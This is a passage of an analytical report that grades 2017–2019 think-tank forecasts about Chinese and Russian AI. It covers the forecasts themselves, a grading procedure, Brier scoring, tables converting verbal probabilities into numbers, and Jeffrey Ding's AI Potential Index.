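# How the 2017–2019 expert forecasts about Chinese and Russian AI turned out

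## The reports of 2017–2019 and the AI they described

Between 2017 and 2019, think tanks and government agencies, most of them American, published many reports on artificial intelligence (AI) in China and Russia. Some only described what the two states were building. Many also predicted how close Chinese AI would come to American AI, how many governments would buy Chinese surveillance systems, and how the Chinese and Russian armed forces would use the new software. As of December 2026, enough has happened to check a fair number of those predictions.

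Two events in the summer of 2017 shaped the reports that followed. On 20 July, China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. On 1 September, Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of the US Congress, opens with both events. Paul Scharre also paired them in his preface to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early study of Chinese military AI.

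### The plan and the remark

Foreign readers disagreed about what the plan was. Four translators worked on it for DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, and they came away with three readings, according to DigiChina's essay *AI Policy and China*. One was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters, though a far-sighted one on governance. The third was that it was a detailed programme that might end with China ahead of the United States. The essay adds that the drafters themselves might admit that their target dates were "educated guesses".

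Chinese AI policy began before the plan. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding pointed out that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before it. Ding dated one turning point to March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who advised on the plan called that match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

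Putin made his remark about AI at an open lesson for schoolchildren. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) places the event in Yaroslavl on the first day of the school year, with videos about icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine, and more than a million schoolchildren expected to watch online. David Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) cites the Russian state outlet RT for the remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Putin also said that a monopoly on AI would be undesirable, that Russia would share its know-how if it led, as it shares nuclear technology, and that drones would decide future wars.

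The famous sentence is about whoever leads in AI and does not predict whether that would be Russia. Meyer noted at the time that "more excitable outlets" had turned it into a Russian plan to take over the world. Sober readers also overinterpreted it. The Congressional Research Service introduced it as an announcement of Russia's intent to pursue AI, and CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described Russian investments as following from it. That is a lot to infer from a talk to schoolchildren, and neither passage mentions the offer to share.

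### What AI could do when the reports appeared

Nicholas Wright gives the fullest description of the technology in any of these reports. He edited *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018), a volume by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. Wright traces the AI boom to deep learning in 2012. A deep-learning system is a network of simple units in layers. During training, a computer adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the network gives the right answer to most of its examples. In 2012 three researchers trained such a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and roughly halved the error rate of the best earlier system. Wright attributed the jump to faster computers, a huge labelled dataset and several moderate improvements in the algorithms.

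By 2018 this had produced two strengths. One was perception, meaning recognising faces, speech, objects and some patterns in large databases. The other was choosing actions in closed environments where a machine could practise almost without limit. AlphaGo, for example, learned from roughly 100 million games before it played Lee Sedol.

Perception systems did very well in tests. The Congressional Research Service reported an error rate of 2.5 percent for image-recognition systems, compared with 5 percent for people. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a Washington think tank, cited US government tests of 127 face-recognition algorithms from 39 developers, in which the rate of failing to find a matching photograph in a database fell from 4.0 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Face recognition was less reliable on the street. An independent report on the London police's system found it wrong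 81 percent of the time. Bad weather and fuzzy database pictures could increase failures, and error rates reached nearly 35 percent for images of darker-skinned women.

Wright wrote that the systems needed vast amounts of data, much of it labelled by hand, and could not take context into account. They also made strange errors. The Congressional Research Service described an experiment in which researchers added a faint pattern, invisible to people, to a picture of a panda, and the software classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

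The reports barely covered language. Wright listed AI's strengths as images, speech, data patterns and games, and did not mention writing or reasoning in words. The Congressional Research Service described a text-reading system that had learned from formal writing such as Wikipedia and could not make sense of Twitter posts. Researchers at Google had already described the transformer, the network design behind later language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, a month before the AIDP. But in November 2019 the Congressional Research Service still classed every existing system as narrow AI, good for one kind of problem, and reported that experts generally agreed human-level AI across many tasks was "many decades" away.

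By December 2026 language models are the centre of the field. General-purpose models write software, prove mathematical theorems and, as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months.

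The forecasters were looking at a technology that was very good at recognising images and poor at almost everything else. China did well at it, and Chinese teams took the top prize at the main international image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017. Anyone extrapolating from that would think first of cameras, large populations to photograph and cheap labour to label the pictures. This reasoning was sensible but could still miss the technology that mattered most a few years later.

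### Who wrote the forecasts, and for whom

Much of this work had readers in Washington who were deciding on budgets, export rules and weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank there, published Kania's study, which drew on public Chinese-language documents. Scharre recommended the study to professionals worried about keeping America's strategic advantage. The Congressional Research Service works for Congress, and its briefing sets out what members might fund, limit or investigate. The first edition, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), opens by saying that the US Defense Department is developing military AI. The November 2019 revision adds "and other nations" to that passage.

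Congress also has the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its legal task is to continually assess economic relations with China and what they mean for American security, according to *China's Smart Cities Development* (Atha, Callahan and colleagues, 2020), a study for the commission. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, assesses foreign armed forces and issues some unclassified judgements.

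Other authors wrote to correct what they saw as mistakes in the Washington debate. Ding, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, built his report around four beliefs he considered myths: that Chinese AI planning started with the AIDP, that China's approach was top-down and monolithic, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, another CNAS report, Gregory Allen (2019) wrote that prevailing American commentary differed greatly from what he had come to believe were the facts. These corrections belong in the record as much as the alarms do, because a sceptic's claim that China would stay well behind was also a forecast.

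Several organisations tried to measure the spread of surveillance technology. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political freedom, looked at Chinese exports in its yearly survey of the internet. Because so little information existed, Steven Feldstein at the Carnegie Endowment compiled an index of AI surveillance in 176 countries, with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. The index records only whether a country has the technology, not how much the government uses it or whether it does so lawfully. *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, tested the charge that China was "exporting authoritarianism" by listing that one company's contracts. Brookings, another Washington think tank, took up the political question of whether Chinese and Russian methods of control were spreading abroad.

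Many of the forecasts come from the volume that Wright edited. It appeared in December 2018 under the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Joint Staff programme that gathers outside experts on questions facing military planners. Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich explained in the opening remarks that the volume was needed because little in-depth work existed on how AI might change countries' domestic politics, and through that the rivalry between them. The 27 chapters cover topics from Chinese "credit cities" to neural networks in hypersonic gliders, and the last part consists of short stories and essays. Ten months later Air University Press published a book edition, Wright's *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019).

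The volume's central claim, made by Wright, is that AI gives large industrial states a plausible way to make their citizens rich while keeping tight control of them. Wright sees this as the first such rival to liberal democracy since the Cold War. Some contributors disagreed. James Lewis wrote a chapter against the idea of China's unstoppable rise, and Shazeda Ahmed, after research on the ground, reported huge technical and administrative obstacles to the credit cities. In opening remarks, the British historian Lawrence Freedman warned that it is "unwise to try to predict the future just by following trends". A disclaimer states that nothing in the volume is US government policy, so each forecast is the view of the person who wrote that chapter and does not have the Pentagon's endorsement.

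### Three terms the reports lean on

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, call today's warfare "informatized" because it depends on sensors, networks and precise information. They expect it to be replaced by "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI becomes critical to military power. Kania lists the uses they envisioned, including autonomous drones and vehicles, intelligence analysis, war games and advice to commanders. Some PLA thinkers even anticipated a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

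*Military-civil fusion* is the Chinese policy of tying civilian and military work together. Robin Cleveland (2019), in *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland*, told a hearing of the US-China commission that it was a "whole-of-nation effort" to link commercial production, institutional research and military programmes. If fusion succeeded, the progress of Chinese internet companies would also benefit the PLA, so a forecast about civilian AI was also a forecast about weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought fusion was already largely in place, and saw few boundaries between companies, universities, the army and the central government. Ding described companies, laboratories and local governments each pursuing their own interests, and thought the level of integration still needed to be tracked.

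A *safe city* is a package of cameras, sensors and software for a city or its police. The best-known seller was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to the Carnegie Endowment, its Nairobi project consisted of 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a command centre supporting more than 9,000 police officers. Safe cities are hard to count because, as Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin note in their count for CSIS, one agreement may cover a whole country, a few streets or a private development. They also left out projects that dealt only with services such as traffic or public Wi-Fi. Totals therefore varied. Greitens (2020) compared several: 18 countries in the Freedom House survey, 43 in a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 52 in the CSIS count, and more than 100 in Huawei's own annual report.

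### Which claims qualify

A claim qualifies for grading if a think tank or government body published it between January 2017 and December 2019, or if someone made it at such a body's event in those years. It must concern China or Russia, and later evidence must be able to support or weaken it. The AIDP doesn't qualify, because a government's plan for itself is a target, but a report that repeated the plan's dates as a forecast does. Putin's sentence is also excluded, as are popular books of the period such as Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, even those the reports cited often. Greitens and the smart-cities study by Atha and colleagues came out in 2020, too late to count as forecasts, but both can serve as evidence about earlier ones.

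The last condition, that a forecast can be checked now, excludes more claims than the date range does. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in fewer than a quarter of the countries of sub-Saharan Africa and wrote that the numbers would likely rise in the coming years. This report includes that forecast because the countries can be counted again. It excludes Grynkewich's forecast that competition for influence between digital democracies and digital autocracies would likely prove a defining feature of the twenty-first century, because it is too early in the century to judge.

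## How a think-tank claim can be graded

Few forecasts in think-tank reports can be graded as written. Most have no date or probability, and many are half a sentence in a paragraph about something else. A grader has to supply the missing parts, and two graders who supply them differently can reach opposite results. It is therefore safer to set the grading procedure before looking at the evidence.

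### From a sentence to a grade

Take Feldstein's 2019 forecast for the Carnegie Endowment that the number of sub-Saharan countries with AI surveillance would likely rise in the coming years.

The grader first copies out the claim word for word, along with the sentences on either side, and then decides what kind of claim it is. This one is a forecast because it concerns a later time and does not depend on anyone taking advice. Next, the grader writes a resolution criterion, which is the observable fact and the date that decide whether the forecast came true. The fact here is the share of the region's countries with AI surveillance. The grader uses Feldstein's definition of AI surveillance because a later count with a looser definition would show a rise even if no city had bought any cameras.

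If a forecast gives a date, the grader uses it as the deadline. If it is worded "soon" or "in the coming years", the deadline is December 2026, which is generous to the forecaster because it is at least seven years after publication. If it is worded "eventually" or "in the long term", it counts as not yet due unless the predicted event has already happened. The grader settles the deadline before looking for evidence, preferably from someone with no stake in the answer, and choosing one of six grades.

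| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The fact came about by the date |
| Partly right | Some parts of the claim came about by the date and others did not |
| Late | The fact came about, but after the stated date |
| Wrong | The date passed and the fact has still not come about |
| Not yet due | The date has not arrived |
| Not gradable | No observable fact would settle the claim, or it depended on a condition that never held |

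If no earlier study has graded a claim, the grade in this report is new, and the test used is listed next to it so that readers can disagree.

Sorting the sentences is difficult because authors mix descriptions, forecasts and recommendations. In the executive summary of *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania writes that China "presently continues to lag behind the United States" in cutting-edge research. This describes 2017, so it can be checked only against conditions that year. A page later, she expects the PLA's habit of aiming at American weak points to "likely persist", which is a forecast. She also writes that the US military "must recognize" a new competitor, which is a recommendation.

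A warning is a forecast with a condition, usually about U.S. policy. "If the United States cuts research funding, it will lose its lead" can be graded only if the cuts happen. Many warnings leave the condition unstated, so the grader must decide whether the author was predicting an outcome or trying to prevent it. If the text implies no condition, the claim is graded as an unconditional forecast.

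### The Brier score

A grade ignores how confident the forecaster was. Two people can both be wrong about an event when one called it a toss-up and the other called it nearly certain, and the second made the worse mistake. The Brier score, the usual measure for this, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

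Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. Someone who gives 0.9 to an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event fails, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens, so 0.25 is the mark that a forecaster with any knowledge ought to beat. (Some studies add up the squared errors for the event and for its opposite, which doubles every number.)

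A confident forecaster can easily score worse than someone who answers 0.5 to every question. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a probability of 0.9 each, and six of them happen. The average squared error is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A forecaster who always says 0.9 has to be right more than 70 percent of the time to beat that score.

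The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects the event's own uncertainty, which the forecaster can't change. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating for effect and hedging for safety both make the expected score worse.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. Of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80 percent likely, about 80 percent happen. It can only be measured over many forecasts, which people tend to forget when they judge a single one. YouGov asked Britons what they would think of a model that gave a tennis player a 49 percent chance of winning if that player then won. Only 42 percent would have considered the model correct and the result slightly unlikely, and 21 percent would have called the model wrong. One surprising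 result does not refute a forecaster who said 0.75, and most of the 2017–2019 reports made too few checkable forecasts for an average score to be informative. This assessment therefore relies mostly on the grades, and Brier scores are useful mainly for groups of claims.

### Turning "likely" into a number

A Brier score needs a probability, but think-tank authors almost never give one, writing instead "will", "likely", "poised to" or "could". Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, ran into this problem in the early 1950s, when an estimate described a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Kent took the phrase to mean about 65 percent. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that Kent's colleagues on the board responsible for such estimates gave him figures from 20 to 80 percent. Kent then proposed fixed meanings. In his table, which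 *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces, "almost certain" means 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" means 75 percent, give or take 12.

Official bodies have since adopted their own scales, and these differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 percent at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60 to 90 percent at NATO. It means 55 to 80 percent in ICD 203, the standard for American intelligence agencies.

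Readers do not reliably follow such scales. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average. Adding a link to the official table hardly helped, because fewer than half clicked on it. Printing the numbers in brackets after the words raised the overlap to 66 percent. The 2017–2019 reports also used words without numbers, and they had no official table defining those words.

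The best evidence on how people read these words is a recent online quiz. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, asked more than 5,000 people to give each of 19 phrases a number from 0 to 100. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the median for each phrase and the range that covers the middle 80 percent of readers. Most participants were native English speakers, and the largest groups lived in Britain and the United States, so they were fairly similar to the audience the think tanks wrote for. Medians are more reliable than averages here because a few people apparently misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", which distorts an average.

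The values in the last column below apply throughout.

| Wording | Median reading (%) | Middle 80% of readers (%) | Probability used |
|---|---|---|---|
| will | 100 | 91–100 | 0.95 |
| almost certainly | 95 | 90–99 | 0.95 |
| very likely, highly likely | 90 | 75–95 | 0.90 |
| likely, probably, will likely | 75 | 60–85 | 0.75 |
| poised to, set to, on track to | no data | no data | 0.75 |
| about even | 50 | 50–50 | 0.50 |
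| unlikely | 20 | 5–30 | 0.20 |
| highly unlikely | 5 | 1–20 | 0.05 |
| will not | no data | no data | 0.05 |
| could, may, might | 40 | 15–60 | unscored |
| realistic possibility | 60 | 25–80 | unscored |

Some of these values are judgment calls. "Will" gets 0.95 rather than 1 because policy writers use the future tense loosely and are seldom certain. "Poised to" appears in Scharre's preface to Kania's study, where China is "poised to be a major player" in the AI competition. The quiz did not include the phrase, so giving it the same value as "likely" is a guess. Where an author combines two such words, as in "will likely", the weaker one sets the value.

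The values for "likely" and "unlikely" have some independent support. When Wintle and colleagues asked people for a best estimate of the probability each word conveys outside any sentence, the averages were 75 and 22 percent, close to the quiz medians. But people disagree about what the words mean, and this affects scores. If an event called "likely" doesn't happen, an author who meant 60 percent should score 0.36 and one who meant 85 percent should score 0.72, but the table gives both 0.56. The table measures what an ordinary reader took from the report, so an author may fairly object that they meant something else by the word.

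Claims that say only that something "could" or "may" happen are not scored, because no probability represents them sensibly. At the readers' median of 0.4, a "could" forecast would score 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it did not, so an author would get the worse score for a correct warning. The more basic problem is that "China could overtake the United States" stays true even if China never does. It is still worth recording whether the event happened.

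These words also affect how people read quantities. Juanchich and colleagues describe experiments in which people completed sentences about a range of outcomes. Participants tended to choose the lowest amount in the range for what "will" happen, and chose an extreme amount for what is "possible". So "China will sell to 60 countries" is best read as "at least 60", while the 60 in "could reach 60 countries" may well be the top of the author's range.

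Grading would still require judgement if an AI model translated the words into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, published in 2026, compared how 19 language models interpret 11 probability expressions with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The models assigned the expressions higher probabilities than people do. A grader who relied on them would treat the think tanks as more confident than their readers took them to be, and would then mark them down for it.

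### One sentence, two versions

Wording mattered in one of the best-known claims of the period, which appeared in two versions. In late November 2017, shortly before Kania's study was released, Reuters reported on it in a story that the South China Morning Post ran as *China racing for AI military superiority over US, says report*. The story quotes her as writing that China has become "a true peer (competitor)" that may be able to overtake the United States in AI. In the summary CNAS posted on its website on 28 November, however, Kania writes that China "sees itself as close to catching up with and overtaking the United States". Anyone comparing the two would suspect that Reuters had misquoted her or that CNAS had softened the text.

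The report contains both versions. The "sees itself" sentence is in the executive summary on page 5, and the sentence that Reuters quoted is in the conclusion on page 46. The web page reproduces only the preface and the summary, so it doesn't include the quoted sentence. The summary does use the words "true peer competitor", but it applies them to the PLA, in a recommendation about what the US military must recognize.

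However, the sentence Reuters quoted from the report's conclusion opens with a concession that the United States "remains ahead in AI for the time being". Reuters left out that clause and started the quotation with a capital letter, as though the sentence began there.

The two versions need different tests. Chinese documents from 2017 could show whether China saw itself as close to catching up. Whether China was a peer depends on the state of the technology in 2017 and on what "peer" means. The claim that China "may have the capability to overtake" can't be graded. The sentence closest to a forecast, on page 33, got much less attention. In it, Kania writes that the United States "seems unlikely to sustain a decisive advantage in the long term". The table converts this to a probability of 0.2 that the advantage lasts, but grading it still requires defining "decisive" and "long term".

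TNW's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) misattributed another claim that same week. It reports that, according to the CNAS analysis, the American lead would last another five years before vanishing. The longer version of the Reuters story in the NZ Herald attributes the figure to Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet. He said at a CNAS conference that he assumed the lead would continue for five years and that the two countries would then "possibly" be at about the same level. TNW dropped the "possibly" and presented one executive's assumption as a think tank's finding. Schmidt's remark still qualifies for grading because he made it at a think tank's event, but it should be graded under his own name and with his hedge.

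A grader who worked from press coverage would therefore have attributed to Kania one claim without its concession and another that she never made. So graders have to take the wording from the original document wherever one exists, and use the whole sentence.

### What earlier scoring exercises found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest exercise of this kind over almost two decades. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on possible futures, and they gave more than 80,000. Most questions offered three answers, roughly no change, more of something, or less of it. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who fitted everything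 into one big theory.

Tetlock wrote his questions before anyone knew the answers, which nobody can now do for the 2017–2019 reports. But we can still compare their forecasts with simple rules, as he did. Kania forecast that Chinese advances in AI "will likely continue", and they did. The rule "whatever is growing keeps growing" would have predicted the same thing, so the forecast's success is very little evidence that the reasoning behind it was good. Grades tell us more about the reasoning when a simple rule would have given a different answer.

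In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and got much more encouraging results. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified. From 2004 to 2011, Barnes had run a trial in his unit that put numbers from 0/10 to 10/10 beside the words in its reports. According to Wintle and colleagues, the analysts resisted at first because they worried that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them.

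Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, so the Canadian trial does not show that intelligence analysts are simply better than Tetlock's experts. One forecast in the trial gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Most countries do not start a war in most half-years, so a question like that is easier than asking where Chinese AI will be in a decade. The sets of claims in this report are hard to compare for the same reason.

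In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti had experts use open sources to assess forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and those about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about physical effects. This is the most encouraging precedent for grading old defence forecasts from public evidence, but it concerns whether a technology would exist. Many of the claims about China and Russia concern who would have more of a technology or who would use it, which also depends on politics.

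Some forecasters grade themselves. In 2000, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings published a book on how far military technology would change by 2020, in which he doubted that a general revolution was coming. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000–2020* (2018), he reviewed those predictions one type of technology at a time and judged that he had been broadly right. Such reviews are rare and deserve credit, but a forecaster who grades his own work knows what he meant, which makes it easy to read his own words too generously.

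The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* covers the report's own yearly forecasts about AI, which were written to be graded later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 48 percent right on a strict count and 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. The forecasters followed the field closely and looked only a year ahead, and they were still right only about half the time. It would be unreasonable to hold a think-tank author writing in 2018 about 2025 to a higher standard. The nine-point difference between the two counts is also a reason to keep "partly right" as a separate grade rather than fold it into a success rate.

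### A quarrel without a criterion

In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that rivalled the best American ones on some tests, a contributor to an online forum about reasoning and AI risk posted a list of what they considered bad predictions about China by well-known members. The contributor argued that the forum had consistently underestimated China, and asked why nobody was admitting it.

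Hardly anyone on the list conceded. One writer replied that he had made no prediction. He had pointed out that a 793-page official American report contained no evidence for one commissioner's statement that China was racing towards human-level AI, and had said explicitly that he was not asserting the opposite. Another, who had said on a podcast that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries, answered that he had been describing the situation as he saw it two years earlier. He compared the charge to blaming someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession. Others agreed that the Chinese models were good but said this did not settle the question, since a country can follow closely behind without racing.

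The critic asked what would count as evidence of a race. The first writer suggested large amounts of computing power concentrated in projects the government owned or contracted. The critic rejected this, arguing that a race needs no central direction and that China was already winning by some measures.

This dispute combined two claims. The first was that Chinese companies could not build models close to the American ones, which test scores at an agreed date could have settled. The second was that the Chinese government was not trying to build human-level AI, which can only be judged with evidence about budgets and orders. DeepSeek's models were strong evidence against the first claim but only weak evidence against the second. The critic was probably right that some people on the forum had underestimated Chinese companies. But the list mixed forecasts with descriptions and with criticism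 of other people's evidence, and by the time anyone proposed a test, each side could tell which test would favor it.

### What the procedure cannot fix

The same complaint applies to any grading done in 2026, because the grader already knows how things turned out and will be tempted to choose the criterion that gives the expected answer. "AI" is especially easy to redefine, because the field's main focus has moved from image recognition to language models. A forecast that China would draw level "in AI" may be right by the tests its author had in mind but wrong by the standard of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The best available remedy is to start with measures that existed when the author wrote, and to give both results where old and new measures disagree.

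Choosing which claims to grade creates another bias. People remember striking forecasts that failed better than dull ones that came true, and they quote alarmists more than sceptics. This report therefore also grades claims that China or Russia would stay behind, using the same six grades and conversion table.

Ten reports that repeat the AIDP's 2030 date should count as one forecast, because grading each separately would greatly overstate the evidence. Forecasts from different sources can also fail for the same reason. The arrival of language models upset many expectations at once, so several misses may reflect a single surprise.

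Claims within a single report can also depend on one another. Suppose an author thinks Chinese companies will likely catch up and military-civil fusion will likely pass their technology to the PLA. If each has a probability of 0.75 and the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A conclusion that needs both steps should be stated with much less confidence than either step, but authors often call it "likely" as well. The grader should grade each step separately. The State of AI Report had a simple version of this problem when it forecast that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. The opposition came, but its effect on the results was still unknown at grading, and the forecast got a partial grade.

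Warnings are hardest to grade when people act on them. Kania suggested in 2017 that the United States could limit transfers of specialised AI chips, and Washington later imposed export controls on them. If a forecast that China would catch up then fails, the author can reply that it would have come true had nobody acted. That may be so, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Washington had done nothing. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. The podcast guest in the 2025 quarrel maintained that talk of a race had helped to start one.

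An unconditional forecast is therefore graded as written, with a note of any policy that plausibly changed the result. If the author stated a condition that was not met, the forecast cannot be graded. Sometimes an author also forecasts what the policy itself will achieve, and that can be checked directly. Kania did so in the same passage, writing that even if the United States cut off technology transfer entirely, which she thought unlikely, China's own capabilities would "remain a strategic challenge".

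## Forecasts of Chinese AI drawn from talent, data and chips

In 2018 nobody could directly measure how good a country was at AI, so analysts estimated how much China and the United States had of the inputs needed to develop it, usually skilled people, data and computer chips. They then inferred which country would lead.

The last step is the weak one because it requires knowing how much each ingredient matters. Ding cited a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely on this question. Forecasters using the same figures could expect China to win if they thought data mattered most, or to fall behind if they thought chips did.

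### Ding's index

Ding made the most explicit calculation of this kind in March 2018. His AI Potential Index estimates each country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. It has four components, which he called drivers: hardware, data, research, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he looked for figures he could express as a share of the world total, and averaged them where he found several. He then averaged the four drivers, weighting them equally.

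| Driver | Measure | China (% of world) | United States (% of world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| Hardware | Funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
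| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| Commercial sector | Equity funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |
| **Index** | Average of the four drivers | **17** | **33** |

China had about half the American score and led in only one driver, data. Ding called the index a first cut and asked readers to pay more attention to the relative sizes than to the exact numbers. Some measures were proxies. For data, he used the number of mobile phone users because he could find a figure for share of the world's data only for China.

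Ding's weights were a guess, so he tested how heavily data would have to count for China to draw level with the United States. He concluded that it would need more than four times the weight of each other driver. His own figures put the threshold a little higher. If data has weight w and the other three drivers each have weight 1, China's total is 20w + 48.5 and the American total is 5.5w + 124.6, so the two are equal when w is about 5.2. Anyone who expected China to lead because of its data was implicitly assuming a weight at least that large.

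Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* treated the index as a measure of quality, but it measures each country's share of inputs such as researchers. A country with half as many researchers might build the same system six months later, two years later, or never, so "half the capability" is hard to interpret. Ding's remarks to Axios are easier to check. He said that some of the rhetoric about Chinese advances was overblown and that the United States still had significant advantages in talent and hardware.

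### The argument from data

According to Ding, Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, called data the "primary means of production" and thought China's lead in it would outweigh its deficits elsewhere. The best-known advocate of a similar view was Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing. Lee argued that AI had entered an age of implementation, in which companies mostly apply methods that others have already discovered. That would favour a country with many competent engineers and a huge home market over one with a few brilliant scientists. Lee and Paul Triolo also wrote in a report that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans, and each payment leaves a record that software can learn from.

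Policy reports repeated the argument and cited figures to support it. Ding cited an estimate by the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that China would hold 20 percent of the world's data by 2020, and a consultancy's projection of 30 percent by 2030, but he also gave reasons for doubt. China's closed internet kept foreign data out as well as Chinese data in. A new data protection law might end the lax privacy rules that benefited Chinese companies. And future systems might need less ready-made data, for example if engineers trained robots in simulations.

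Allen made a more basic objection in 2019 that data is usually useful for only one purpose. A large collection of medical records doesn't help a company build a driverless car. So we can learn little from a country's total amount of data without knowing what it will be used for.

In his chapter of the volume by Ahmed and colleagues, James Lewis called China's supposed data advantage a "fundamental misunderstanding". Chinese companies had data on hundreds of millions of Chinese users, but distrust of their services abroad confined them largely to China. Facebook and Google served users worldwide and, by his estimate, had access to twice as much data. Lewis had little confidence in that comparison, though, because different kinds of AI need different kinds of data. The only advantage he granted China was looser regulation, and his best example was biotechnology.

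In the next chapter of the same volume, Chris Demchak of the US Naval War College reached the opposite conclusion. Demchak listed four advantages that would decide a conflict involving AI, and gave China three of them. One was scale, which included a large population, a large economy and the enormous volumes of data that Chinese companies, universities and agencies were gathering. The others were foreknowledge of what adversaries would do and strategic coherence, the ability to set a national goal and make everyone work towards it. Demchak wrote that democracies held only the fourth advantage, speed, and were "on trend" to lose it.

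Demchak's count of three advantages against one assumes, like Ding's index, that each ingredient matters equally, but it includes no figures that a reader could reweight. Demchak also concedes that neither side yet had as much foreknowledge as it wanted. The chapter's case for China is strongest on scale, which is at least measurable.

The most important AI systems of the 2020s needed data in which China had no special advantage. Language models learn mainly from text and computer code, most of which developers collected from the public internet, where much of the text is in English. Payment records and street-camera footage contributed very little. Lee's argument failed as a forecast of who would lead in AI generally, but it holds up better for applications such as face recognition, where companies could use data from their own customers and cameras.

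### Allen's four weaknesses

Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and asked officials, military researchers and executives what they lacked. The four weaknesses that came up most often were top talent, technical standards, software frameworks and semiconductors.

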